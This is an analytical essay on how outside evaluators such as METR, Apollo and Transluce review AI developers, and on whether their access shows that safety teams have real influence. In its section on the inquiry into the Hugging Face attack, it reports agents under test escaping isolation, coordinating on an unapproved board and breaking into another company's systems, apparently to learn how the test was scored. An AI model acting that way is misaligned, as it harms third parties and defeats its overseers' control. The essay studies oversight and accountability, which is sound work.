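Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy and on new steps to strengthen its safety practices. If Anthropic accepts that it crossed the threshold and then makes a significant sacrifice in response, that will be good evidence of a real check. It will be weaker evidence that Anthropic's own safety team acts as one, because METR was the first to raise the alarm publicly.

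Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help rivals go faster and so increase the danger.

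That argument is plausible, but a company could use it to hide almost anything important, because evidence about the most dangerous capabilities is also the most useful to competitors. The public has to trust METR's judgment that the redacted material wouldn't change the conclusions. This is better than trusting only Anthropic, since METR has no product to sell.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

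The attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of outside review, one done after something had gone wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August.

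METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test's scoring worked rather than stealing the answers.

OpenAI's staff disagreed over how much METR should see. According to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, had the opposite worry. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

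Both worked on safety, so their disagreement wasn't simply between safety staff and the business. The person with more authority wanted tighter limits, and the company adopted limits. We don't know whether Glaese's view led to that decision or the lawyers would have insisted on limits anyway.

METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Such an investigation can explain why the agents attacked, but not who at OpenAI had foreseen the danger. The claim that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring came out later, in the press and a letter from members of Congress. If the claim is true, the most important fact about the safety staff's influence was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

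A lawsuit could uncover more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, ITPro reported. In a civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what they must hand over. OpenAI would have much less control over the scope than it had in METR's inquiry, but lawsuits are slow, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees much.

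### What employee-like access means at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, researchers from outside organizations who work inside a developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised them "employee-like access". A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. The company said it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant evidence, so it will let outsiders see it and share their reasoned conclusions.

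Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what was cut.

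These terms are much better than those for the August reviews, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have offered them from the start. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had published its own proposal the day before the deal, asking for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

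The exclusion of architecture is the most serious gap because it covers the opaque designs that OpenAI's dismissed researchers had been warning about. Anthropic says architectural details carry a high risk of leaking. METR could still study how such a model behaves, but might not learn that safety staff had objected to the design before anyone built it.

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less freedom than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Only METR has third-tier access so far. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

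Anthropic also chooses its own reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report but had not done so for the August one. A reviewer chosen by the Trust would depend less on the goodwill of the executives under review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November, and gave each of the four organisations a different task.

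Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look at training, testing and use within the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will probably also assess the company's monitors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests of finished models are good enough.

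Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

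Many safety researchers think this falls short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' tasks were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In a post quoted by NPR, Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly.

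OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thought the agreements plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but he didn't think they met Altman's pledge. He thought they deserved some credit because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily.

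The critics have the stronger argument for now. Ordinary employees can usually message a colleague without asking the company to approve the conversation, and METR's team at Anthropic shows that much broader access is possible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) also supports the critics, arguing that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo accepted less access in November and described the pilot as a first step.

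But the two companies are more alike than the headlines suggest, since Anthropic's first-tier evaluators also have narrow tasks and weaker rights to publish than Apollo does.

| Reviewer | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR on misalignment, Anthropic's August report** | Anthropic supplied its internal report and nothing else | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Anthropic could cut anything, but cut nothing |
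| **METR inside Anthropic** | METR has broad access, outside a few categories that Anthropic excludes | METR, without approval | Anthropic, within narrow limits that METR may dispute publicly |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Anthropic allows a narrow investigation of one chapter | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic, which can refuse approval |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | The two agree on claims, models and periods | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI, for confidentiality, and Apollo may explain the effect |
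| **METR at OpenAI** | The two agree on one training run, and METR sets its priorities within it | METR | OpenAI, for confidentiality |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI's tests of trained models | Transluce | OpenAI, for confidentiality |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | OpenAI's need to monitor and correct training runs | Goodfire, as the work progresses | OpenAI, for confidentiality |

The scope of an outside review matters more for judging a safety team than redactions do, though redactions get most of the attention in public arguments. Nobody notices when a reviewer wasn't allowed to ask a question, but readers can see that a passage is missing and ask why, especially if the reviewer explains how the cut affected the conclusions.

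### Influence or quality

Most of these reviews assess a model, a test or an argument about risk. They can show whether a company's safety staff are careful, which matters because executives would be right to ignore a team that does poor work. They provide much less evidence about whether executives listen to those staff.

Most of the changes that outsiders can trace in Anthropic's risk reports were revisions to the text after reviewers objected, with no change to the company's plans for training or releasing models. Such revisions improve a report, and perhaps the people who wrote it, but they don't show whether those people have any influence over a launch.

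A negative review is also ambiguous. The survey in the February report may have been weak because safety staff designed it badly, or because the company cared about the deadline and gave good staff too little time. METR's published summary doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would suggest that the team lacked power.

Transluce's agreement includes the study most relevant to whether safety work influences OpenAI's decisions. In 2027, Transluce plans to examine how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If Transluce can see what product managers intended before the results arrived, it could compare their plans with what OpenAI then did. The final approval documents alone would show only that somebody considered the results, which is a much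 weaker finding.

METR may be able to do something similar at Anthropic, since its right to publish covers the company's practices as well as its models. Six people with nearly the same access as the risk assessment teams could follow several launches from first plan to release and record which advice executives accepted or refused. METR hasn't announced such a study, and may reasonably think its few researchers should look for dangerous behaviour instead.

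Outside reviewers can also change a safety team's influence while trying to observe it. Staff in the interview studies often got their way by citing lawyers or journalists, and a safety researcher can now cite METR. An executive who would have ignored a private memo may act if a respected organisation is about to publish the same point. The safety team's advice would then have more effect, but outsiders would find it harder to tell how much of that effect was due to the team.

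### Whether outside review can become a reputational asset

Outside reviewers bring a company trust for the same reason safety teams do. Most people will never read METR's assessments, but they may remember that Anthropic gave METR access. OpenAI's announcement named four respected organisations before any of them had found anything, so the company could benefit from their reputations immediately.

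Anthropic published its agreement with METR shortly before a planned stock market listing. Investors like to hear that someone independent is watching for disasters. Some may also have liked METR's main finding, that AI is helping the company improve its products twice as fast, though the same finding would alarm regulators.

Money is a smaller problem than access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. It reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't study unreleased models unless developers let it in, and the developers decide whom to invite back. There was a similar dependence in Gujarat, where auditors who relied on the plants they inspected for their next job reported far less pollution than there was.

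Goodfire's position is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz took the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but thought its assignment looked much like contract work. A firm that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs may make the models safer, but it shouldn't be considered much of a supervisor.

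An outside reviewer that examines several companies at once depends less on any one of them for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one company dropped out after a harsh verdict while its competitors stayed, its absence would be easy to notice. The companies still approved which private information METR could disclose, but METR reported that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

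METR has so far done better than a reviewer kept for show would. It said publicly that Anthropic had argued badly for a conclusion, may have crossed its own threshold, and had removed most of the best evidence. Anthropic knew about the first criticism when it gave METR broader access in October, although it could have found a gentler reviewer if it only wanted praise.

However, none of these assessments of Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was high, so we don't know how the company would respond to a reviewer who did. We may learn this about OpenAI first. Apollo's pilot there lasts four months, and if its reports are unfavourable, we will see whether OpenAI extends the arrangement, narrows it or invites another reviewer.
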